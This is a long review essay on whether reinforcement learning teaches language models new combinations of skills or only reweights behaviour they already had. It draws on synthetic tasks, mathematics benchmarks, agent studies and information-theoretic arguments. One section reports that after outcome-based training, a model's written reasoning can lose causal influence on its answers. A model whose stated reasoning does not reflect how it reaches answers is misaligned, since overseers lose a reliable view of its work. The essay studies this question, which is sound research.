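The Countdown results would predict this shift away from right-heavy proofs. But the model from before reinforcement learning was not publicly available, so Park and colleagues used the fine-tuning data instead, and fine-tuning itself might have caused some of the shift. The percentages also cover only the proofs the model wrote, so they don't show whether it failed more often on right-heavy ones.

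### Chess, move by move

Chess puzzles also let researchers check each step of a solution, because the best move at every turn is known. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model received a reward only if it got every move in a puzzle right. The researchers estimated the probability of each legal move before and after GRPO by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

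On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why the larger models' success rate within 16 attempts barely improved.

They describe the promoted moves as nearly absent before training. A 5% threshold is high for that description, since a move with a probability of 4% would appear at least once in nearly half of all sets of 16 attempts. These moves were improbable, but GRPO could sample them often enough to reinforce them, unlike the full solutions to the hardest grammar problems.

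Still, the pattern was not a simple sharpening of the model's preferences, which would mean raising every old probability to the same power and rescaling. That formula fitted the new probabilities only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot between positions. After training, the models also considered more alternatives at each turn but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

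### Do the written steps show how the model works?

All of these studies assume that the steps a model writes reveal something about how it reaches its answer. One reason to trust this assumption is that a model rewarded only for its final answers can still write mostly valid reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports an audit of 1,768 correct solutions to logic problems from one such model. About 95% of the roughly 89,000 steps followed logically, and in 89% of the solutions, the earlier steps were enough to establish the answer.

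A valid step may still have little influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures this influence by cutting off a model's reasoning at successive points and checking how much the probability of its final answer changes. It compares the results before and after reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym. For 19 of them, the reasoning had less influence after training. For 17, it also became less useful to another model trying to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

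On puzzles about rearranging a matrix, accuracy rose while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. When the reasoning did little to affect the answer or help another model, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a procedure that the model never writes out.

The concern is smaller for the grammar and the circuits, where each line has to start from the previous result and a program can check it. But a macro also leaves out the intermediate steps. The program can check whether the model merged them correctly, but not whether the model computed each one internally or recognised the whole expression at once.

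## Does the effect appear outside synthetic tasks?

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills comes from tasks that researchers invented to test this. Because they chose the atomic skills, they could measure each one separately and keep particular combinations out of training. Researchers can rarely do either with ordinary mathematics and programming problems.

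### Why ordinary problems are harder to judge

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3. Solving it could count as one atomic skill or as a composite of three: splitting the equation into two cases, solving each case, and adding the solutions, 5 and 2. A model could also skip these steps by noticing that the solutions are equally far from 3.5 and so add up to 7. If training improved the model's score on such problems, we could not tell from the answers alone whether it had learned to chain the steps, made fewer mistakes in one step, or changed its method. The combination is also unlikely to be new to the model, since pretraining data probably contain many worked solutions to similar equations.

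A gain at large k on an ordinary benchmark may come from learning to combine skills, but it could have other causes. A stronger test would vary only whether the training problems require combining skills. Researchers also need the model from before reinforcement learning as a baseline, which the study of Lean proofs lacked.

### Linking ordinary problems together

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, come closest to such an experiment. They used a language model to join pairs of problems from the MATH dataset. In one pair, the first problem is the equation above, and its answer, 7, becomes X. The second is to simplify an algebraic expression that contains the number 1. They replaced the 1 with Y and added the condition that Y is 6 less than X. The answer to the second problem stays the same, but finding it now requires solving the equation first. Motwani and colleagues built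 their MATH chains in a similar way.

Xu and colleagues then trained four Qwen3 models with GRPO, either on 12,000 original problems or on composites made from them. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks and two that cover other subjects:

| Model size | Original problems | 12,000 composites | 199,000 composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
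| 8 billion | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| 14 billion | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| 30 billion | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

The largest model gained the most partly because it scored so low on the original problems, below even the 14-billion-parameter model. Three runs with different random seeds gave similar results, so the low score wasn't bad luck, but the training settings may not have suited that model.

Two control runs with the smallest model tested whether the link mattered. When the same pairs appeared in one prompt without a link, average accuracy was 24.8%, lower than after training on the original problems. When the model received the linking value, accuracy was 28.0%, about the same as after training on the original problems. The gain therefore depended on the model having to find the value and then use it.

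These controls isolate composition better than those in any other study of ordinary mathematics discussed here, but they don't fully separate it from difficulty. A linked pair is harder than either problem alone, and providing the linking value makes the pair easier. Difficulty matters because, late in ordinary training, the model solved about three quarters of the original problems in every rollout, so those problems gave GRPO no learning signal.

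The errors suggest that training on composites helped for reasons beyond their difficulty. Xu and colleagues read 40 answers in which a model without this training failed a composite even though it could solve both of its parts separately. In 22 of them, the model failed to link the parts correctly, for instance by carrying over the wrong value. Training on composites reduced these failures to 7 and errors within the parts from 18 to 6. Training on pairs also helped with chains of three problems, as it had with string functions. The smallest model scored 69% on these three-problem chains after training on pairs and 40% after training on original problems.

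The study provides less evidence about whether the trained models gained abilities their starting models lacked. On AIME 2024, the smallest model's pass@32 was 66.7% after training on composites and 56.7% after ordinary GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 30. But that comparison leaves out the starting model. Yue and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can lower pass@k at large k, so training on composites may only have prevented that loss.

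### Claims of gains over the starting model

Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) expands the range of problems a model can solve. When Wu and colleagues tested ProRL, however, its clearest gains were on Reasoning Gym puzzles, not ordinary benchmarks. Learning to combine skills could explain the puzzle gains, but nothing in ProRL's design isolates it as the cause.

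Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report much larger gains on mathematics. They repeated three steps for three rounds:

1. **Find the limit.** They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed.
2. **Add help from a teacher.** Another model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model had solved only after many attempts or not at all. The model then learned to imitate these solutions.
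3. **Reinforce.** They ran GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The totals imply that the trained models failed on only 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

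This result is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning because the method also uses a teacher's solutions, and distillation can raise pass@k at every k. Cai and colleagues compared their method only with the starting models and ordinary GRPO. A run with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning would help separate the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning. In addition, the curriculum sorts problems by how often the model solves them, which may not correspond to how many skills they combine.

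Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved 15.2% of MATH-500 problems on its first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. The DeepSeek model's answers may have been cut off or in the wrong format. In that case, a few dozen worked solutions could have raised pass@256 by teaching the model to finish its answers and format them correctly. Ordinary GRPO alone raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the 33.3% it reached with the curriculum.

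A curriculum can also work without a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that models whose training shifted gradually from easy problems to hard ones stayed ahead of the starting models at higher k. The tests covered ordinary mathematics and puzzles such as Countdown. Harder Countdown problems have more numbers to combine, but harder grade-school mathematics problems are just the ones the model gets wrong more often, so a gain on them could come from almost any improvement.

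### Better execution and a "coverage wall"

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, found little sign of new solutions in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH using GRPO, then sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem at a range of temperatures (higher temperatures make sampling more random). They compared each model at its best temperature, because a model that looks weaker at one temperature may do better at another.

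The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved most on problems it could already sometimes solve. Its success rate rose by up to 35 points on test problems it had previously solved in about 60% of attempts. But it solved no test problem that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts, and only two such problems in a sample of the training set. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall."

To find out what had improved, they used a language model to grade the plan and the execution of each solution. The plan was correct if the solution included every essential step, and the execution was correct if those steps contained no errors. Even the smallest model usually had a correct plan. Larger models were much better at execution, and GRPO improved execution more than planning. GRPO reduced elementary mistakes and basic lapses of logic but not errors in high-school mathematics.

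Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success could depend heavily on irrelevant wording, such as whether it had written "unit" or "block" in one problem. After training, its accuracy varied much less with sampling temperature. We would expect this if GRPO mainly made familiar steps more reliable.

However, MATH-500 may be a poor test of whether models learn new combinations. Its problems take three or four steps on average, and the models could already plan most of them, so training had little to add. Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions, where problems also tend to have several valid approaches, which makes them harder to grade against a single plan.

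They also built an artificial task in which a model had to infer a sequence of actions from indirect clues and then apply it. At first, training raised coverage only slightly. The gain grew when they removed misleading cues or reduced the number of possible actions, and grew further with four times as much training data. So the limit seen in mathematics doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't widen coverage.

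Losses on some problems may also hide gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower it. This suggests that too much training on easy problems causes some of the loss, though hard problems don't necessarily combine many skills.

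*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the stricter position that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the starting model already contains. That position is compatible with the gains above if the starting model had a small but nonzero chance of solving the newly solved problems.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *LUMOS* (2026) compares models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and reports that the advantage of reinforcement learning narrows at the largest size. It attributes the advantage that remains at that size to more efficient sampling. But the advantage could also have narrowed because the larger model had less left to learn. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the benefit of training on composites did not shrink with model size.

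### How earlier fine-tuning changes the comparison

What a model learned just before reinforcement learning also affects whether the training appears to widen coverage. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch so they could apply reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. After only 4 billion of the 50 billion pretraining tokens, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. However, some runs at this early stage failed to improve, and the reported figures exclude them.

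Reinforcement learning raised pass@32 only when the model had not already been fine-tuned. When supervised fine-tuning on the same questions came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model how to solve these questions, so reinforcement learning only refined that ability.

Yet after about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the two routes reached similar pass@32. They differed mostly in where reinforcement learning started. If reinforcement learning comes first, it accounts for the whole gain, but if it follows fine-tuning, fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain. The comparison also used only 32 attempts, so it can't show whether the pretrained model would have caught up at larger k.

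Fine-tuning does not always prevent later gains at large k, as the string-function experiment shows. The outcome probably depends on whether fine-tuning already covers the kind of solution that reinforcement learning will reward. Pretraining can also cover such solutions, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw starting models catch up even when GRPO began from a pretrained Qwen model.

Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly math and reasoning text to pretraining increased its gains much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters. This fits the view that reinforcement learning needs suitable skills to build on, but the extra text could have supplied either the atomic skills or examples of those skills being combined.

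### Agents that search, program and use tools

An agent is a model that acts over several turns, for instance by running a search and reading the result before deciding what to do next. Some agent tasks are clearly composites. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is and then search for that person. The tasks in the function-calling pilot study by He and colleagues lacked this kind of dependence between steps.

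Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on more than one text. Half of the questions needed two dependent searches, and half needed two independent ones. They then gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of both kinds, along with 100 mathematics problems that did not involve searching:

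| Type of problem | Solved before | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics without searches | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities specifically on tasks that require sequential searches. The table doesn't support that, because the gain was exactly the same when the searches were independent. The gain could also be due to chance, since a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if training made no difference.

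With a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model on questions with dependent searches, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%. Its searches were a little more varied, which could improve its results at 64 attempts even if it had learned no new skill. Neither model benefited noticeably from searches after the second, so training had not taught longer chains. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as reweighting.

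Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger effects. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on four kinds of task and varied how many turns the agent could take. The table gives pass@8 in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
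|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid (FrozenLake) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming (DeepCoder-MT) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries (InterCode-SQL) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

The trained model was better only when it had enough turns. To see why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations on the grid and 46.8% in programming. But after the researchers inserted a mistake, it did better in about two thirds of cases. It also finished the task from there more often, succeeding 51.3% of the time against 38.6% on the grid and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming.

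Performance on whole tasks therefore became more reliable without a general improvement in individual steps. This is some of the best evidence from less artificial tasks that reinforcement learning can improve something that tests of single steps don't measure. But the improvement seems to be in recovering from errors, which is different from learning to use the result of one skill as the input to another.

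Recovery takes extra turns, so it helps little when the agent has few turns. An agent that Zhu and colleagues trained with varying turn limits scored 38.1% on programming with a quarter of the turns, compared with 34.0% for the starting model.

They also measured how probable successful attempts at a set of command-line tasks were under each model. The starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions only somewhat lower probabilities than its own, but these small differences added up over a whole attempt. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228, which means that the trained model's successful attempts were roughly 10^99 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting model.

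This shows how steps that are each plausible can be very improbable together, but the ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in ability. The ratio covers every word of the agent's reasoning, so harmless changes in phrasing also increase it. In an attempt 10,000 tokens long, an average difference of 0.023 per token would produce a ratio this large. The starting model could also succeed with many attempts worded differently, and its overall chance of success depends on their combined probability.

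## What could show that reinforcement learning did more than reweight?

Any trained behaviour can be called "reweighted", because an ordinary language model already gives it some probability. At each step, the model turns finite scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every finite answer that the sampling rules permit has a positive probability, though many correct answers are too improbable for anyone to observe. Yuan and colleagues likewise note that any reasonable model would in theory solve everything with unlimited attempts.

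By this argument, pretraining also only reweights, yet nobody in this debate thinks that pretraining teaches nothing. A network with random weights already gives every finite answer a positive probability. If it chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular 1,000-token proof with probability 10^-5000. In this sense, the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights is true whatever an experiment finds, so it can't explain why some experiments succeed and others fail.

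Requiring that an answer start with a probability of exactly zero doesn't help either. In the grammar experiment, the sampler draws only from the five most probable tokens, so it can never draw the sixth, even if the model gives it a probability of 4%. A slight update to the model can lift that token to fifth place and make a set of answers possible for the first time.

The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights is testable only if its defenders say in advance what result would count against it. The experiments in this debate suggest four such results.

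### Failure in a fixed number of attempts

The simplest test gives the original and trained models the same number of attempts and counts a behaviour as new if only the trained model produces it. Similarly, Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a chosen threshold. Ideal reweighting can push questions over that threshold, so passing such a test shows a gain in practical access but doesn't rule out reweighting.

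The verdict also depends on the number of attempts. These are Wu and colleagues' results for one type of dice puzzle from Reasoning Gym, as the percentage of puzzles each model solved at least once:

| Attempts per puzzle | Starting model | After reinforcement learning (ProRL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 82 |
| 64 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 48 | 100 |
| 8,192 | 100 | 100 |

With four attempts, the trained model seems to have a skill that the starting model lacks, but with 8,192 attempts the difference disappears. Ruling out very small probabilities is also impractical, since it would take about 30 billion failed attempts to be 95% confident that a success rate is below 10^-10. The least arbitrary limit on attempts is the number of rollouts in the training run, because that determines what training could have found, although a longer run would then change what counts as new.

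A tight token limit can make a model fail at something it could do with more tokens, which may have happened with the grammar and the circuits. Lucky guesses can make a model seem more capable than it is, so Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes and reporting how many were guesses.

Researchers can avoid sampling by calculating the probability of a known solution directly. Wu and colleagues did this with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved, the perplexity of this reasoning was 1.41 under the starting model and 1.28 under the trained one. Over 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the text about 10^42 times as likely under the trained model. Direct calculation can measure probabilities too small to detect by sampling, but each calculation covers only one wording of one solution.

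### A procedure the starting model never uses

Under a stricter test, a procedure for solving problems counts as new if it is valid, the trained model uses it repeatedly, and it appears in none of the starting model's sampled answers.

The macros that Abdulsalam and colleagues found are the best candidates. In the circuit experiment, the fine-tuned model used none of the macros missing from its examples, but after GRPO it used several of them correctly. In the grammar experiment, discovery of new macros peaked at around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of the macros the model wrote had appeared at earlier checkpoints. This reuse matters because a single valid shortcut could be an accident.

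A macro may still be missing from the starting model's answers only because the researchers sampled too few answers. GRPO can reinforce only macros that the model has already written, so each update may only reweight the previous version of the model. Many small reweightings can still lead to behaviour that the original model would practically never have produced.

The same data can also look more or less novel depending on how the experimenter divides the task into atomic skills. For example, the trained model learned to simplify X OR (Y XOR Y) to X, which training had never required. This is a new skill if each simplification counts separately, but if the skill is "drop any part whose value never changes", the model has only applied it to another case. Similarly, if following nested function calls is an atomic skill that Llama learned in pretraining, the string-function problems required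 no new kind of skill.

### Improvement on tasks outside training

Improvement on a task the model was never rewarded for would also be evidence against pure reweighting, because the ideal formula doesn't cover such tasks. The clearest example is the rise from 17% to 35% on Countdown after practice with string functions.

But an improvement could have a trivial cause, such as a habit of finishing answers in the right format. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show how large an improvement can be when the rewards contain no information about correctness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with rewards assigned at random. Their proof that these rewards contain no such information is that if a run were repeated with the same random draws but a different answer key, the model would write the same answers, get the same rewards and end up with the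 same weights.

Mao and colleagues trained a model with random rewards on prompts that told it to solve a maths problem but gave a string of random tokens as the problem. Its accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. This training can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the model was presumably making better use of what it already knew.

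Random rewards are a useful control. For the model at the end of its main pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3, so most of the gain from correct rewards depended on information about which answers were right. After the model had trained on another 5 billion tokens of more specialised data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, though, and random rewards lowered accuracy at some later checkpoints.

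If a gain also appears under random rewards, we can't attribute it to feedback about correctness. But a gain that needs correct rewards could still come from reweighting existing behaviours, because the rewards may only make some of them more likely. The Countdown comparison had no random-reward control, but it did include a model trained on single string functions, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from better formatting.

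### A failed prediction from the starting model

Another test is to predict the result of training from the starting model and then check the prediction. For instance, ideal reweighting leaves the relative frequencies of correct answers unchanged, so if the starting model reaches the correct answer by algebra three times as often as by trial and error, the trained model should too.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains why researchers have to check this separately for each prompt. Suppose the starting model solves an easy problem half the time and uses trial and error in 10% of its correct answers. It solves a hard problem 1% of the time and uses trial and error in 90% of those. Across both problems, trial and error accounts for about 12% of correct answers. If reweighting makes success nearly certain on both, that share rises to 50%, even though the mix of methods on each problem is unchanged.

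Real training often departs from the prediction of ideal reweighting. In *Echo Chamber*, models converged on one style of solution, although correct answers in the other styles would have earned the same reward. Ideal reweighting could produce this result only if nearly all the correct answers to nearly every problem were in that style from the start. But settling on one of three familiar styles is not a new skill, so the result counts against the idealised formula but not against the broader idea that training selects among existing behaviours.

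Mao and colleagues found another reason why such predictions fail. They trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On answers written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 respectively. How a model responds to training therefore depends on more than the answers it trains on.

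Qu's framework makes the looser prediction that a model that never samples complete solutions won't improve. When Gemma improved despite having failed every test problem, Qu attributed the improvement to Gemma's rare successes on the training prompts. This explanation is plausible, but it shows how hard the reweighting view is to refute. After any surprising improvement, its defenders can search for an earlier success and, if they find none, say the search was too short. A fair test would fix the number of samples and the success threshold in advance, but Qu offers no principled way to choose the threshold.

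### Twenty small changes or one new behaviour?

Part of the disagreement is about whether to describe a change in terms of single steps or the whole chain of steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5. It completes the whole chain with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.95, the model completes the chain with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Making each step 1.9 times as likely has made the whole chain about 376,000 times as likely.

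This is a small reweighting of single steps, because the model already took the right step half the time, but it looks like a new behaviour when whole answers are measured. The starting model had about a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model succeeds in about one attempt in three. Both descriptions are accurate, so we can't conclude from small changes in single steps that the model's overall behaviour also changed only slightly.

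*Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) measured this in a real model, Qwen2.5-32B. The starting model wrote answers to AIME 2024 problems, but the researchers used the trained model's token wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed enough. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model's accuracy. Inserting about 29 of the starting model's tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to 8%.

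The team concludes that training steers the model towards reasoning it could already access. But the starting model needed the trained model to choose the tokens that the researchers changed. If it had a 50% chance of getting each of 38 choices right, it would get them all right about once in 275 billion attempts. This overstates the difficulty, because accuracy rose gradually as the researchers changed more tokens, so many answers probably did not need all 38. Still, changing only a few tokens can make a very improbable answer common.

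*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that most changes are modest. At the positions where training changed the probabilities most, 89% to 99% of the trained models' top choices were already among the starting model's top three. After one type of training, however, the most likely first token in answers to AIME problems was one that the two starting models had given average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4%. But a first token may just set the format of an answer, so even a large change there is weak evidence of a new skill.

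### How much information rewards can provide

Information theory gives a measure that doesn't require a cut-off between rare and absent. Picking out a behaviour with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so picking out the correct chain in the ten-step task, which has probability 10^-10, takes about 33 bits. This is only a little over four bytes, but rewards may supply it very slowly. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, a reward of 0 or 1 provides on average

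H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, at p = 0.5. When success is rare, the reward is almost always 0, and another 0 tells the learner almost nothing.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts needed for 33 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | about 410 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | about 2,900 |
| 10^-10 | 3.5 × 10^-9 | about 10 billion |

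The last row matches the roughly ten billion rollouts that direct training needs for one success. A curriculum that adds one choice at a time keeps the success rate near 0.1, so it can supply the same information in about 70 rollouts. This is close to the 105 rollouts it takes to get one success at every stage.

The amount of information stored in an update is weak evidence of how common a behaviour was before training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%. They argue that reinforcement learning needs less capacity because all its useful information is in the rewards, whereas fine-tuning also has to store irrelevant details of the text it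 imitates.

Such a small update doesn't prove that the model could already do the task, because 26 bytes is 208 bits, in principle enough to pick out a behaviour with a probability of about 2 × 10^-63. The model probably could already do it, though, since a different evaluation quoted in the same paper puts the untrained model at 88.2%.

Counting bits also leaves out computation. As Mao and colleagues point out, a maths problem with a unique answer already contains the information needed to determine it. A model may still be unable to work out the answer, and training can make it able to without giving it any more information about the answer. The 33-bit calculation applies best when the right choices are arbitrary, like the digits of a secret code. When the right choices follow from the problem, a model may need much less information from the reward.

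### Theories that fine-tuning only selects

The same problem affects broader theories that fine-tuning mainly selects from what a model learned in pretraining. One is the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that supporters and critics have been debating different things because the hypothesis lacks a precise definition.

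One proposed measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. Such a program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small change to the weights. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model lets short programs do well on many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

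However, getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, much shorter programs reached the same performance. One could say that post-training brought out an existing ability, or that it supplied much of what the model still lacked. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists.

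"Selecting" can describe anything unless it is limited in some way. Choosing among three known styles takes at most 1.6 bits of information, whereas picking a particular 1,000-token proof out of uniformly random text takes about 16,600 bits, and selecting the proof is then no different from writing it. The theory that reinforcement learning just selects can be proved wrong only if it specifies the options before training or limits how much information the selection may use.

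Anthropic's *persona selection model* applies the idea of selection to a model's character. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many human-like characters in pretraining, and that post-training adjusts how it plays one of them, the Assistant. This could be true even if reinforcement learning teaches new skills, because a familiar character can learn to do new things. It is also unclear what the account rules out. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes that the account leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. A longer post on *the persona selection model* raises the questions of whether models will remain as persona-like when developers use more reinforcement learning, and how anyone would notice if they did not.

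### Does the comparison with human learning help?

Yuan and colleagues justify the word "new" by comparing models with people. In John Anderson's theory of skill acquisition, a learner begins by following instructions step by step. With practice, the instructions become procedures that the learner can carry out without recalling each instruction, and steps that regularly follow each other merge into one. Anderson treats the result as an acquired skill, even though the learner could already perform every step.

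We judge whether people have learned a skill by how reliably they perform it. A learner driver who can use the clutch, gear lever and accelerator separately might change gear smoothly once by luck. We say the driver has learned to change gear when it works nearly every time, even if one of the previous 1,024 attempts might also have succeeded. By that standard, a model that goes from completing a chain once in a million attempts to completing it about a third of the time has learned something, though it hasn't yet mastered the task.

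Calling this a skill doesn't settle the dispute, because Yue and colleagues' claim is about which solutions the starting model could already sample.

Using the same word also doesn't show that models and people learn in the same way. The model trained on string functions still wrote out the result of each function, which is more like following instructions reliably than merging steps. Macros are closer to what Anderson described, because one written step replaces several. But the resemblance is only in what the model writes, and none of these tests measure what happens inside the network.
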